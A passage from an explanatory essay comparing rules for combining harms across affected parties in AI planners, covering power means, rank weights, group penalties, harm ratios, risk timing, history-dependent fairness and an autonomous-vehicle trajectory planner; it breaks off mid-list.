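The weighted lottery gives David some chance, and each extra person on the other side improves that side's odds, which answers Kamm and Scanlon's complaint that Cait makes no difference. It still loses two-thirds of a life on average. Muñoz reports an objection from Nien-Hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, who consider an officer sharing out scarce armour among soldiers. They argue that the officer owes the soldiers armour, and that a chance of armour is not itself a good.

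Parfit allows that a coin toss has some value because it gives everybody a chance, but he thinks the extra deaths outweigh it. On that view, the answer should depend on how many extra deaths there would be. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but suggests that a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. A toss there would lead to half an extra death on average, compared with two in David's case. Weighing equal chances against expected deaths in this way seems sensible, though somebody still has to decide how many expected deaths an equal chance is worth.

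### The German rule for unavoidable accidents

In its rule for unavoidable accidents, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable. The rule also forbids distinctions by personal features, which iMOVE Australia's summary lists as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. This would rule out the quality-adjusted life years that Leben was willing to consider. The federal Cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results, according to Traffic Technology Today.

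The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries may apply to different decisions, even though they seem to conflict. Programming every car to brake earlier reduces injuries without choosing a victim, whereas deciding that a car should swerve into one pedestrian because there are five ahead means weighing the one against the five. But every car could also be programmed to swerve towards the smaller group, which would reduce injuries too. Whether that is permissible then depends on whether we judge the policy or the individual swerve, as it did in Fried's vaccine case.

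Sen's first objection also applies to reducing the number of injuries. A car that only minimised the number of people injured would kill one person to spare two others a broken wrist. The commission gives the protection of human life top priority, so a car that followed its report would have to count deaths before injuries.

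## Are there workable rules between the mean, the worst case and the count?

If benefits count as zero, one formula covers all three rules. The planner raises each party's harm score to a power p, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the lowest total. At p = 1, the total is the ordinary sum. As p approaches 0, every positive harm raised to that power approaches 1, so the total approaches the number of parties harmed. As p grows, large harms increasingly outweigh small ones, until the largest harm determines the choice.

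| p | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | C |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 2.41 | C |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.99 | A |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 | B |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.63 | B |

C ranks first when p is below about 0.66, A from there to about 0.77, and B above that. A ranks first in this narrow range because it harms fewer parties than B and harms its main victim less than C harms its own.

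With power p, a harm twice as large counts 2ᵖ times as much. A designer can therefore choose p by asking how many people losing 0.1 would be as bad as one person losing 0.2. An answer of two gives p = 1, and an answer of four gives p = 2. Suppose a planner must take either 0.5 from one party or 0.1 from each of ten. If it minimises the plain sum (p = 1), it takes 0.5 from the one party, but above about p = 1.43 it takes 0.1 from each of the ten.

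Under any finite power, enough small harms add up to a large one, but a higher power raises the number needed. In Jones's case, the number rises from a million viewers at p = 1 to a trillion at p = 2, which is over a hundred times the world's population. A finite power also breaks the ties that the minimax-harm rule leaves, much as leximin does.

Economists have used this formula for decades to measure poverty. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, take each poor person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line, raise it to a power α, and average over the whole population. The poverty line acts as the baseline, and anyone above it counts as zero. At α = 0 the measure is the headcount. At α = 2 it corrects the headcount's worst fault, which is that taking money from the poorest person can lower it. In the earlier example, such a transfer reduced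 the headcount, but it raises the sum of squared shortfalls from 0.80 to 0.97.

*The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010), a retrospective by the three economists, traces the formula to Thorbecke's work advising on food poverty in Kenya, where he wanted a measure that he could break down by region. Sen's measure doesn't allow this, because each poor person's weight depends on how many others are less poor. The formula instead raises each person's shortfall to a power, so the national figure is the average of the regional figures, weighted by population. A planner that uses powers can likewise score each party separately and add up the results.

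### Which powers are acceptable?

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, coined the word "malfare" for a society's aggregated harm, as the counterpart of welfare. He starts with five conditions that economists usually apply to welfare. In terms of harm scores, they are roughly these:

- Malfare rises when any party's harm rises.
- It stays the same when parties swap harms.
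- It doesn't jump when harms change slightly.
- A party that suffers the same harm under two actions has no influence on which of them ranks higher.
- Multiplying every harm by the same number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

An older theorem shows that any measure meeting all five must rank actions by a sum of powers or of logarithms. Cousins adds two conditions to fix the units. Doubling every harm must double malfare, and if everyone's harm is 1, malfare must be 1 too. The only formula left is the power mean,

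((h₁ᵖ + … + hₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

which, for any positive p, ranks actions in the same order as the sum of powers. Taking the root at the end puts malfare in the same units as the harms, so a designer can compare one party's harm with the figure for everyone.

None of this determines p, so Cousins adds the condition that malfare must not rise when harm moves from a party with more to a party with less, if the total stays the same and the gap narrows. Suppose two parties have harms of 0.6 and 0.2, and a transfer makes them 0.4 each. At p = 0.5 the sum of powers rises from 1.22 to 1.26, so the planner would refuse the transfer. At p = 1 the sum stays the same, and at p = 2 it falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The condition therefore requires p to be at least 1.

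Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, shows that the same result follows from a weaker condition, that some small transfer of harm from the most harmed party to the least harmed does not make things worse. If the transfer must make things strictly better, p has to be above 1, which also excludes the plain sum.

Counting fails the conditions on transfers and rising harms, just as the poverty headcount failed Sen's conditions, and the count jumps when an unharmed party suffers even a tiny harm. Setting p to 0 in the power mean gives the geometric mean, not a count. The geometric mean is zero whenever anyone is unharmed, so A, C and D all score 0 and B comes last with 0.1.

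In the four-action example, accepting the transfer condition leaves only B, because A and C win only at powers below 1. How convincing this is depends on why someone wants to count the people harmed. Someone who thinks each harm wrongs its victim may believe that harming five people slightly is worse than harming one person more. They would reject the condition, and Cousins's theorem gives them no further reason to accept it. Cousins accepts that powers below 1 are mathematically valid and might describe an unfair system, but he advises against building such a system on purpose.

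Powers of 1 or more also have a practical advantage. If the planner's estimate of each party's harm is within 0.05 of the truth, its estimate of malfare is too. At lower powers, the error in malfare can be larger. At p = 0.5, raising each of C's four zeros to 0.05 raises C's malfare by 0.10.

### Weighting harms by rank

Weighting harms by rank also gives large harms more influence. An ordered weighted average, which economists call a generalised Gini function, sorts the harm scores from largest to smallest and multiplies them by a fixed list of decreasing weights. Unlike the power mean, it works with negative scores, so the calculation can include benefits.

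With five parties, the weights could be 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Action A then scores

(5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.4) / 15 ≈ 0.09.

B scores 0.10, C 0.30 and D 0.33, so A narrowly wins. A's three benefits still offset some of the harm, but they count for less because they come last in the order. If the largest harm gets a weight of 0.5, the next 0.2 and each of the others 0.1, A's score rises to 0.21 and B wins.

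Cousins describes a simpler family of rules that mix the mean with the worst case. The planner multiplies the largest harm by t and the mean harm by 1 − t, then adds them. It chooses A until t reaches about 0.26, and B after that. If it can also take action E, which leaves everyone at the baseline, it chooses A only until t reaches about 0.12. Of the rules in this section, this is probably the easiest to explain to the people affected, since it has only one number to choose and both parts are familiar.

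Cousins also derives rank weights from his game between the Dæmon and the Angel by restricting the Angel's choices. Suppose the Angel must give the Dæmon a 5/15 chance of one position, a 4/15 chance of another, and so on down to 1/15, but may decide which position gets which chance. The Angel will give worse positions higher chances, so the Dæmon's expected harm is the ordered weighted average.

Foster and his co-authors object that Sen's rank weights respond too little to a person's own condition and perhaps too much to everyone else's. If the worst-off party's harm grows from 0.6 to 0.9, that party's weight stays the same, whereas squaring the harms gives each extra unit more influence than the last.

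With rank weights, a harm that is the same under every action can still change which action the planner chooses. Suppose the weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, from the worst harm to the least, and a robot can take one of two routes. The first harms one worker by 0.6 and another not at all, and the second harms them by 0.4 and 0.35. If a third worker is unharmed on both routes, the scores before dividing by 6 are 1.8 and 1.9, so the robot takes the first. If the third worker suffers a harm of 1 on both routes, the scores are 4.2 and 4.15, so the robot takes the second. This dependence on the third worker breaks the fourth of Cousins's conditions, and it means the planner has to score everybody even to compare two actions that affect only a few.

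### A penalty for harming one group more than the rest

Rules based on powers or ranks treat every party alike, so they can't account for whether the victims all belong to the same group. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, so the sum is 1,000 for both. Most of us would feel quite differently about the two policies if one's victims all came from a poor minority and the other's were effectively random.

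Their remedy is the penalty that could spare Billy. They add it to the sum when a listed group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. The table applies this rule to the four-action example, with each party listed as a group of one, a margin of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

| Action | Sum of harms | Average harm | Largest harm minus average | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
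| A | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

Only C incurs the penalty, which moves it from third place to last. B would have won without it.

A narrowly avoids the penalty. If its first party lost 0.65, the total would be 0.75. At 0.66 the gap passes the margin and the total becomes 1.76, which puts A behind D. The choice between A and D can therefore depend on a difference of 0.01, which is smaller than the likely error in most estimates of harm. The penalty is also fixed, so it doesn't increase when an action makes the victim's position worse or singles out a second group. A penalty that grew with the excess over the margin would avoid both problems.

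A large penalty also creates a bad incentive. The rule compares a group with the population's average, so the planner can avoid the penalty by raising that average. If C also took 0.3 from each of the other four parties, the first party's harm would be only 0.48 above the average, so no penalty would apply and the total would be 2.1. The original C totals 2.9 with a penalty of 2, so the planner would prefer the version that also harms the four bystanders.

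Someone also has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues point out that the usual categories, such as gender and ethnicity, aren't enough, because a new motorway might most harm a mixed, middle-class neighbourhood. They suggest the list might include every small set of people, say up to five. But a set's average harm can never exceed the harm to its worst-off member, so if every group has the same margin, this adds nothing to listing each person separately. Listing individuals can also stop the penalty from distinguishing the two policies. If the planner knows who the 1,000 victims are, each one's harm is far above the average even if they are scattered across the city, so both policies incur the penalty and their totals are equal again. To avoid this, the designer has to leave individuals off the list or give them a wider margin than neighbourhoods and minorities.

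### Adding only comparable harms

Beckers and colleagues suggest that their approach also explains why one death seems worse than any number of headaches, since the person who dies is a group of one. But a finite penalty can't give that result. If a death scores 1, a headache scores 0.01 and the penalty is 100, then 10,101 headaches are worse than the death.

Limited aggregation is one rule that falls between the mean, the worst case and the count. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a version in which people's claims to avoid harm count only if they are strong enough relative to the strongest claim in the case. The planner adds up the claims that pass this test and ignores the rest. Broken legs might be serious enough to weigh against a death, while headaches are not, however many there are. Unlike the thresholds used in counting, this cut-off depends on the gravest harm at stake, and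 harms above it are added at their full size.

The main objection is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third action that nobody takes. Norcross's trolley driver must choose between causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. Suppose a death scores 1, a broken leg 0.1 and a headache 0.01, and a claim counts only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the strongest claim.

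| Tracks open to the driver | Claims that count | Driver chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Death or legs | Both | Death |
| Legs or headaches | Both | Legs |
| Death or headaches | Death only | Headaches |
| All three | Death and legs | Headaches |

The first three rows form a cycle, so the rule gives no ranking of the three tracks. It still gives an answer for any definite set of options, but the answer can be odd. With all three tracks open, the driver chooses the headaches. If someone then blocks the track with one person on it, which the driver wasn't going to take, the headaches start to count and the driver breaks a million legs instead.

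A defender can reply that the headaches do matter less when a life is at stake. This is plausible when the driver might take the track that leads to the death. It is harder to accept for a planner that generates its own options, because whether it considers some terrible action may depend only on how long its search ran. Discarding the terrible options first would help, but the planner would then need another rule to decide which options to discard.

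Like the penalty's margin, the cut-off causes a jump. If a billion people's harms each rise from 0.049 to 0.051, the total counted against a death rises from 0 to 51 million.

### Harm ratios

All of these rules require comparing one party's harm with another's. *Harm Ratio*, by Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, proposes a fairness test that avoids such comparisons. The test applies when a group must choose a single outcome for everyone, and it defines "harm" differently, as what some people lose because the choice favours others.

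An outcome has an individual harm ratio of 1 if no alternative would more than double one person's utility while making at most one other person worse off. In the group version, a group can object to an outcome if an alternative would raise every member's utility by a large enough factor. To find that factor, add the number of people objecting to the number the alternative would make worse off, then divide by the number objecting. One person who would gain at the expense of three others can object only if her utility would more than quadruple, while three people who would gain at the expense of one need a factor of only 4/3. The test compares each person's utility only with her own utility under other outcomes, so it doesn't matter if people's utilities are measured in different units.

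The individual version can be very lenient. In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, one outcome gives three people utilities of (1, 1, 0) and the only alternative gives (0.1, 0.1, 1). The first outcome passes even though the third person gets nothing, because switching to the alternative would hurt two people and the test allows a switch to hurt only one. Neither outcome passes the group version. The third person can object to the first outcome because her utility would rise from 0 to 1, an infinite proportional gain, and the other two can object to the second because their utilities would rise tenfold.

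Ebadian and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, some outcome passes the group test if the planner can mix the available outcomes. The planner can find one by maximising the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare. In the example, it would choose the first outcome about 63% of the time, giving average utilities of roughly (0.67, 0.67, 0.37). A robot that faces the same choice every day could do this, but a planner that has to pick once may find that no action passes. When the outcomes are ways of sharing out indivisible goods, even checking whether one passes the individual test is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for large cases.

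Maximising the product is still a usable rule when nothing passes the test. Ebadian and colleagues computed harm ratios for 321 participatory budgeting elections in five Polish cities, where residents voted on which local projects to fund. Maximising the product gave the lowest group harm ratios, and maximising the sum came close. Maximising the sum did much worse at dividing indivisible goods, where it often left somebody with nothing.

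The product is poorly suited to harm scores, however, because it requires utilities that are never negative, and Ebadian and colleagues leave open the case in which every outcome is bad for everyone. A planner would have to convert each harm into a level of welfare, and its choice would then depend on where the welfare scale has its zero. If all five parties in the four-action example start at 1, the product is 0.92 under A and 1 under E, so the planner chooses E and leaves everyone alone. If they start at 2, the product is about 35.2 under A and 32 under E, so the planner chooses A and takes 0.6 from the first party.

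## What changes when harms are uncertain or build up over a plan?

The rules so far take one list of harm scores for each action. Usually, though, an action can turn out in several ways, each with its own probability and list of scores, and the planner will act again later, perhaps harming the same party. It therefore has to average over outcomes and add up harms over time, as well as combine the parties' scores. The order of these steps doesn't matter under the mean rule, but it can change which action the planner takes under the minimax-harm and count rules.

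### Before or after the coin lands

Suppose a planner has to cause one unit of harm. It can put all of it on party 1, toss a fair coin to decide whether party 1 or party 2 bears it, or give each party half.

| Option | Mean expected harm | Largest expected harm | Expected largest harm | Parties at risk | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm party 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
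| Toss a coin | 0.5 | **0.5** | 1 | 2 | **1** |
| Give each half | 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.5** | 2 | 2 |

The mean harm is the same for all three options. The minimax-harm rule has two versions. The planner can work out each party's expected harm and then take the largest, which economists call judging *ex ante*, before anyone knows the outcome. The largest expected harm is 0.5 for the toss and 1 for harming party 1, so this version favours the toss. Or the planner can find the largest harm in each possible outcome and then average over the outcomes, which is judging *ex post*. Someone loses 1 however the coin lands, so under this version the toss is no better than harming party 1.

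Counting has the same two versions. A planner that minimises the number of parties at risk will choose to harm party 1 rather than toss a coin, because the toss puts a second party at risk. A planner that minimises the expected number of parties harmed is indifferent between the two options.

Judging *ex post* also makes it matter whether the parties' risks are correlated. Suppose fifty people each face a 1% chance of death, with a death counted as a harm of 1. If they all ride one bus, the expected largest harm is 0.01, since either everyone dies or nobody does. If they drive separately and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one dies is about 40%, so the expected largest harm is about 0.4. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, but an *ex post* minimax-harm planner strongly prefers the bus.

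Amor et al. (2015), in *Egalitarian Collective Decision Making Under Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty*, call the gap between the two orders the "Timing Effect" and show that it disappears for an egalitarian rule when the planner grades outcomes by how possible they are instead of assigning probabilities. The simplest case is a planner that judges every prospect by the worst that could happen. Under the toss, the worst harm to each party is 1, and the largest harm in each outcome is also 1, so the order makes no difference.

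They also prove a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem. If the parties and the group all treat risk in this cautious way, and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group's rule must be egalitarian. So whether a planner should add up harms or protect the worst-off depends partly on how it should treat risk. But a planner that considers only the worst possibility is open to Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago.

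### Is a fair chance worth anything?

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem by arguing that tossing a coin to decide which party is harmed is better than certain harm to party 1, because the toss gives the parties equal chances.

A planner that minimises the largest expected harm favours a coin toss, as Diamond does, but it has trouble acting on the outcome. Suppose the coin picks party 1. The planner can now harm party 1, for a largest expected harm of 1, or toss again, for 0.5. It tosses again, and unless something stops it, it keeps tossing and never acts. To stop, it has to account for the earlier toss, which already gave party 1 a fair chance.

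Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have defended judging by final outcomes. They argue that if you know you would prefer one option with full information, whatever that information turned out to be, you should choose that option now. Both parties prefer the toss to an option that takes 0.55 from each of them for certain, because the toss gives each an expected harm of only 0.5. But whichever side comes up, one party loses 1 and the other nothing, and a planner that protects the worst-off would then prefer that each had lost 0.55. The planner can predict this before the toss, so by their argument it should choose the certain loss.

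The drawback is that the planner overrides a choice both parties would make for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can answer that the parties agree only because neither knows who will lose, much as people accept a vaccine that will kill a few of them. I don't think their principle counts against Diamond's original case, though.

If somebody has to lose 1 unit either way, tossing a coin makes no outcome worse, so a planner can judge plans by their outcomes and still use a coin to break ties.

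Hypothetical retrospection, a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, combines the two viewpoints. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds a planner on it. The planner evaluates a decision from the standpoint of each possible outcome, but uses the probabilities available when the decision was made. In the paper's example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives. The planner chooses the action with the lowest probability of regret.

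### Risks as people perceive them

Governments often choose between policies with the same expected harm, and they don't treat them all as equal. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, try to explain their choices by the way people perceive probabilities. People tend to act as though small probabilities were larger than they are, and large ones smaller. Heidari and colleagues therefore replace each person's probability of harm, pᵢ, with a perceived probability w(pᵢ), and look for the policy that minimises w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ) while the expected number of victims stays fixed. One standard formula, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is

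w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the curve bends and β sets its height. With β = 1, it overstates probabilities below about 0.37 and understates those above. If α is 0.5, the totals for one unit of harm among a hundred people are:

| Policy | Actual expected harm | Total perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| One certain victim | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between two people | 1 | **0.87** |
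| Even lottery among three | 1 | 1.05 |
| Even lottery among all hundred | 1 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that when β is 1, the coin toss between two people has the lowest total for every α below 1.

Their closest real example is the lethal-injection machines used in some American states, which had two sets of syringes and two switches. Two people threw the switches at the same moment, and a computer picked one set of syringes at random to inject, discarded the other, and erased the record. The harm is the guilt of having killed someone, and each executioner had a 50% chance of being free of it. On this model, adding a third executioner would have increased the total harm.

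Heidari and colleagues offer such cases as suggestive evidence and don't recommend the policies. In their model with β = 1, an even lottery among three or more people is always perceived as more harmful than one certain victim, so a planner that minimised perceived harm would pick one victim rather than draw lots among a hundred people. This fits less well with research they cite showing that people find it especially troubling to single somebody out.

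Beckers and colleagues also multiply the size of each possible harm by a weighted probability, w(p), before adding. But, as in their reply to Norcross, they allow for people ignoring small probabilities as well as exaggerating them. In their example, a driver has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash at the speed limit and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at the speed limit and 0.6 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer the speed limit. Giving the tiny probabilities zero weight reproduces that preference, because the expected harm falls to 0 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed.

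After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans exaggerated the risk of flying and drove instead, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to underweight rare risks they know from experience and overweight those described to them, although a recent bad experience can reverse this.

That may well be right about people, but it makes the weights a poor guide for a planner, because the same one-in-a-million risk can count for nothing or for a lot depending on how someone learned of it.

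### Two steps, three choices

Now suppose there is no uncertainty, but the planner acts twice. At each step it can do harms of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 2) to parties 1 and 2. These are some of the plans it could follow:

| Plan | Total harms | Mean total | Largest total | Parties harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) twice | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| (3, 0), then (0, 3) | (3, 3) | **3** | **3** | 2 |
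| (3, 0), then (2, 2) | (5, 2) | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| (3, 0) twice | (6, 0) | **3** | 6 | **1** |

A planner that applies the minimax-harm rule at each step chooses (2, 2) both times, because the largest harm at that step is then 2 instead of 3, and the parties end up with (4, 4). If it applies the rule to the whole plan, it harms one party by 3 at the first step and the other by 3 at the second. The parties then end up with (3, 3), which is better for both.

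The fewest-harmed rule goes wrong in the opposite way. At each step, it ranks (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally. Over the whole plan, it ranks (6, 0) above (3, 3), because harming party 1 again doesn't increase the number of parties harmed. The mean rule avoids (4, 4) but ranks (6, 0) and (3, 3) equally.

Most planning methods work one step at a time, usually backwards from the end. For each state, they find the best way to finish from there, then use those results to choose the step before. This relies on a principle of Richard Bellman's, which Kolker and colleagues state for cases where a policy's value is its expected additive utility. When harms are summed, harm already done adds the same amount to every way of finishing, so it can't affect which is best.

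With a maximum, the best next step can depend on who has already been harmed. After a first step of (3, 0), the best second step is (0, 3), but after (0, 3) it is (3, 0). The planner has the same three choices in both cases, so it can't choose correctly in both unless its state records who has already lost. Counts have the same problem, because another harm to party 1 leaves the count unchanged only if party 1 has already been harmed.

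### Remembering who has lost

One remedy is to include each party's running total of harm in the state. The planner then treats "party 1 has lost 3" and "party 2 has lost 3" as different situations and can choose different remaining actions for each.

A planner that remembers the totals still has to look ahead. If it only minimises the largest total after each step, it will start with (2, 2). Its possible totals are then (5, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 4), so it chooses (2, 2) again.

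A planner can look ahead using ordinary methods if it gives each step a penalty equal to the increase in the largest total. The penalties are 3 and then 0 for alternating, 2 and then 2 for choosing (2, 2) twice, and 3 and then 3 for choosing (3, 0) twice. They always add up to the final largest total, so the planner can minimise their sum. It can minimise the number of parties harmed in the same way, by adding a penalty of 1 the first time it harms each party.

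*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of fairness that depends on history. In one example, two countries share 80,000 vaccine doses over four months. One schedule sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first schedule B gets none for the first two months.

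To tell these schedules apart, somebody has to decide when to check. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness looks after every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

The planner scores how the parties stand at each check, then combines the scores. If it adds up the smaller country's total at the end of each month, the first schedule scores 60,000 and the second 100,000. The timing of the checks matters for harms too. In the two-step example, the worst-off party's total harm is 3 after each step if the planner alternates, and 2 and then 4 if it chooses (2, 2) twice. A planner that adds these figures scores both plans at 6, while one that looks only at the end prefers alternating.

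Reducing each check to one inequality score also hides who was behind. If A is ahead this month and B is ahead by the same amount next month, we might call them even, but the two scores would also be equal if A had been ahead by that amount both months. For such cases, Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up each party's distance from the average over time and only then comparing the parties.

A finite memory is provably enough only if the parties' standing can take finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute it from the history. Running totals with no upper limit don't meet this condition, although a planner that runs for a limited time can still store them.

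A larger memory also means more situations to learn about. FairQCM, an algorithm by Alamdari and colleagues, reduces this work by reusing experience. For example, after giving a doughnut to one of five customers, it calculates what would have happened if the customers had started with different totals. In simulations of doughnut sharing and bank lending, it learned fairer policies than the other learning methods they tried. Both tests were small, with episodes of 100 and 40 steps, and neither used a minimax rule.

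### Letting the past fade

Longer plans are harder because the number of possible states grows with the parties' running totals, as Kumar and Yeoh (2025) point out in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. If ten parties can each gain up to 1 per step and the planner rounds totals to whole units, 10,000 steps give about 10,000 levels per party, or 10⁴⁰ combinations.

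Their remedy is to let the past fade. At each step, the planner multiplies the old total by a number γ below 1 before adding the new amount:

new total = γ × old total + latest amount.

If the weight of each amount fades by a factor of γ per step, the total can never exceed the largest possible step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and a largest step of 1, that limit is 100 however long the plan runs, and an amount loses half its weight after about 69 steps. Ten parties still give about 10²⁰ combinations of totals, so fading stops the growth over time but does little to limit the growth from adding parties.

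Kumar and Yeoh tested this on a learning program that distributed two items per step among ten parties, two of whom usually had more to gain. With full memory, the program learned fair policies for episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no memory. Programs with fading memory continued to learn. A γ of 0.9 was enough when the goal was to maximize the product of the parties' utilities, but protecting the worst-off required a longer memory, with a γ of 0.99.

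Every program trained for a total of only a million steps, or a hundred episodes of 10,000 steps each. So the result shows that full memory is hard to learn with, but it doesn't show that full memory can't work. A planner could also store only how far each party is ahead of the lowest, as one of Alamdari and colleagues' programs did. Those gaps stay small if the planner keeps the parties roughly level, but Kumar and Yeoh didn't include this kind of memory in their comparison.

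Fading is also a moral choice. Kumar and Yeoh describe Alice, who receives items alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. With full memory, the planner gives everything to Bob until he catches up, which may be unfair to Alice, since she took nothing from him. With fading memory, he has less to catch up on. Fading seems reasonable for doughnuts or half-minute delays, but it is much harder to accept for a permanent injury, which is just as bad 69 steps later.

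If remembered harm fades too fast, the planner repeats the original mistake. Suppose the first step was (3, 0). The planner should now choose (0, 3), but if γ is below 1/3, party 1's remembered harm has dropped below 1. The planner then chooses (2, 2) because it gives the lower remembered maximum, which brings party 1's real total to 5.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

The other remedy is to compare entire policies, which are rules for what to do in every state. Zhang and Shah (2014) do this for the maximin-welfare rule in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*. They maximise the lowest expected return of any party, plus a tiny multiple of the average. The average breaks ties like the one between C and E, so the planner never rejects a change that makes one party better off and no party worse off.

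A planner can maximise the lowest expected return among the parties by solving a linear program, an optimisation whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the variables. The variables are how often the planner expects to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each party's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The program maximises a number z that may not exceed any party's return, which makes the lowest return as high as possible.

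This becomes slow when there are many states, so they also treat the problem as a game. One player picks a policy, and an opponent picks the party whose return will count, rather like Cousins's Angel. The algorithm works like this:

1. Solve a small version of the game with a few policies and parties. The solution is a mixture of policies and a set of weights on the parties.
2. Find the policy with the highest weighted sum of returns, and add it to the game if it beats the current mixture.
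3. Find the party that does worst under the current mixture, and add it if the opponent would gain by picking it.
4. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

The second step is an ordinary problem of maximising a sum, so step-by-step methods can solve it. Maximin over policies thus becomes a series of averaging problems with changing weights.

Zhang and Shah tested their approach on a simulated factory in which four work cells share twenty units of a resource. These are the expected returns:

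| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 180 | 198 | 216 | 235 | 830 |
| Highest total | 117 | 184 | 291 | 444 | **1,036** |
| Maximin | **251** | **251** | **251** | **251** | 1,002 |

In this factory, maximin more than doubles the lowest return and reduces the total by about 3%. That loss is far below 36%, the general bound on the price of fairness for four parties. The linear program took 22 minutes to find the policy. The game method took 35 seconds, but because it used approximations, its lowest return was 240 instead of 251.

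The cells are exactly equal because the policy chooses some actions at random, and the figures are averages over those choices. Zhang and Shah take the expectation before the minimum, so they judge *ex ante*. Alamdari and colleagues score each complete history before taking the expectation, so they judge *ex post*.

The two-step example shows how expected totals can hide a large loss to one party. Suppose a planner without memory tosses a coin at each step to choose between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each party's expected total is 3, the same as if the planner had alternated, so an *ex ante* rule ranks the two policies equally. But half the time the coin lands the same way twice, and one party loses 6. The expected largest total is 4.5, which is worse than the 4 from choosing (2, 2) twice. If the planner instead keeps running totals and penalizes each increase in the largest one, it alternates, and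 neither party loses more than 3.

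## How do planners behave when they are built on these rules?

To find out what an aggregation rule does, we would need to compare two planners with the same task and harm scores but different rules. Zhang and Shah come close with their factory, where they compare the maximin policy with the one that has the highest total. George and colleagues tried several rules on agent 3's crossing, but didn't compare how the other agents fared. Most researchers who build a rule into a planner compare it with a planner that ignores other parties. That test can show that considering others makes a difference, but not which rule does so best.

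### A car that weighs the average, the gaps and the worst case

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several rules in one planner for self-driving cars, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. Leben's algorithm is for crashes, whereas this one runs throughout the drive. At each time step, the car does the following:

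1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps those in the highest level that contains any.
3. It works out a cost for each remaining path from its risk, comfort and progress.
4. It starts along the cheapest path, then plans again.

One condition for a valid path is that its risk does not exceed a maximum acceptable level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that level, the car stays behind. If no path is valid, the planner chooses the one with the lowest risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress.

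The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go. For the harm, Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a model to American crash records. It depends heavily on how much the collision changes a road user's speed:

change for A = relative speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B).

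If a 1,400 kg car meets a 100 kg bicycle and rider at a relative speed of 45 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 42 km/h and the car's by 3 km/h, so their harm scores are very different. The model treats people in vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists, and does not include age, gender or quality of life.

The risk cost is a weighted sum of these terms:

- the average risk to all road users;
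- the average gap between the risks of each pair of road users;
- the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.

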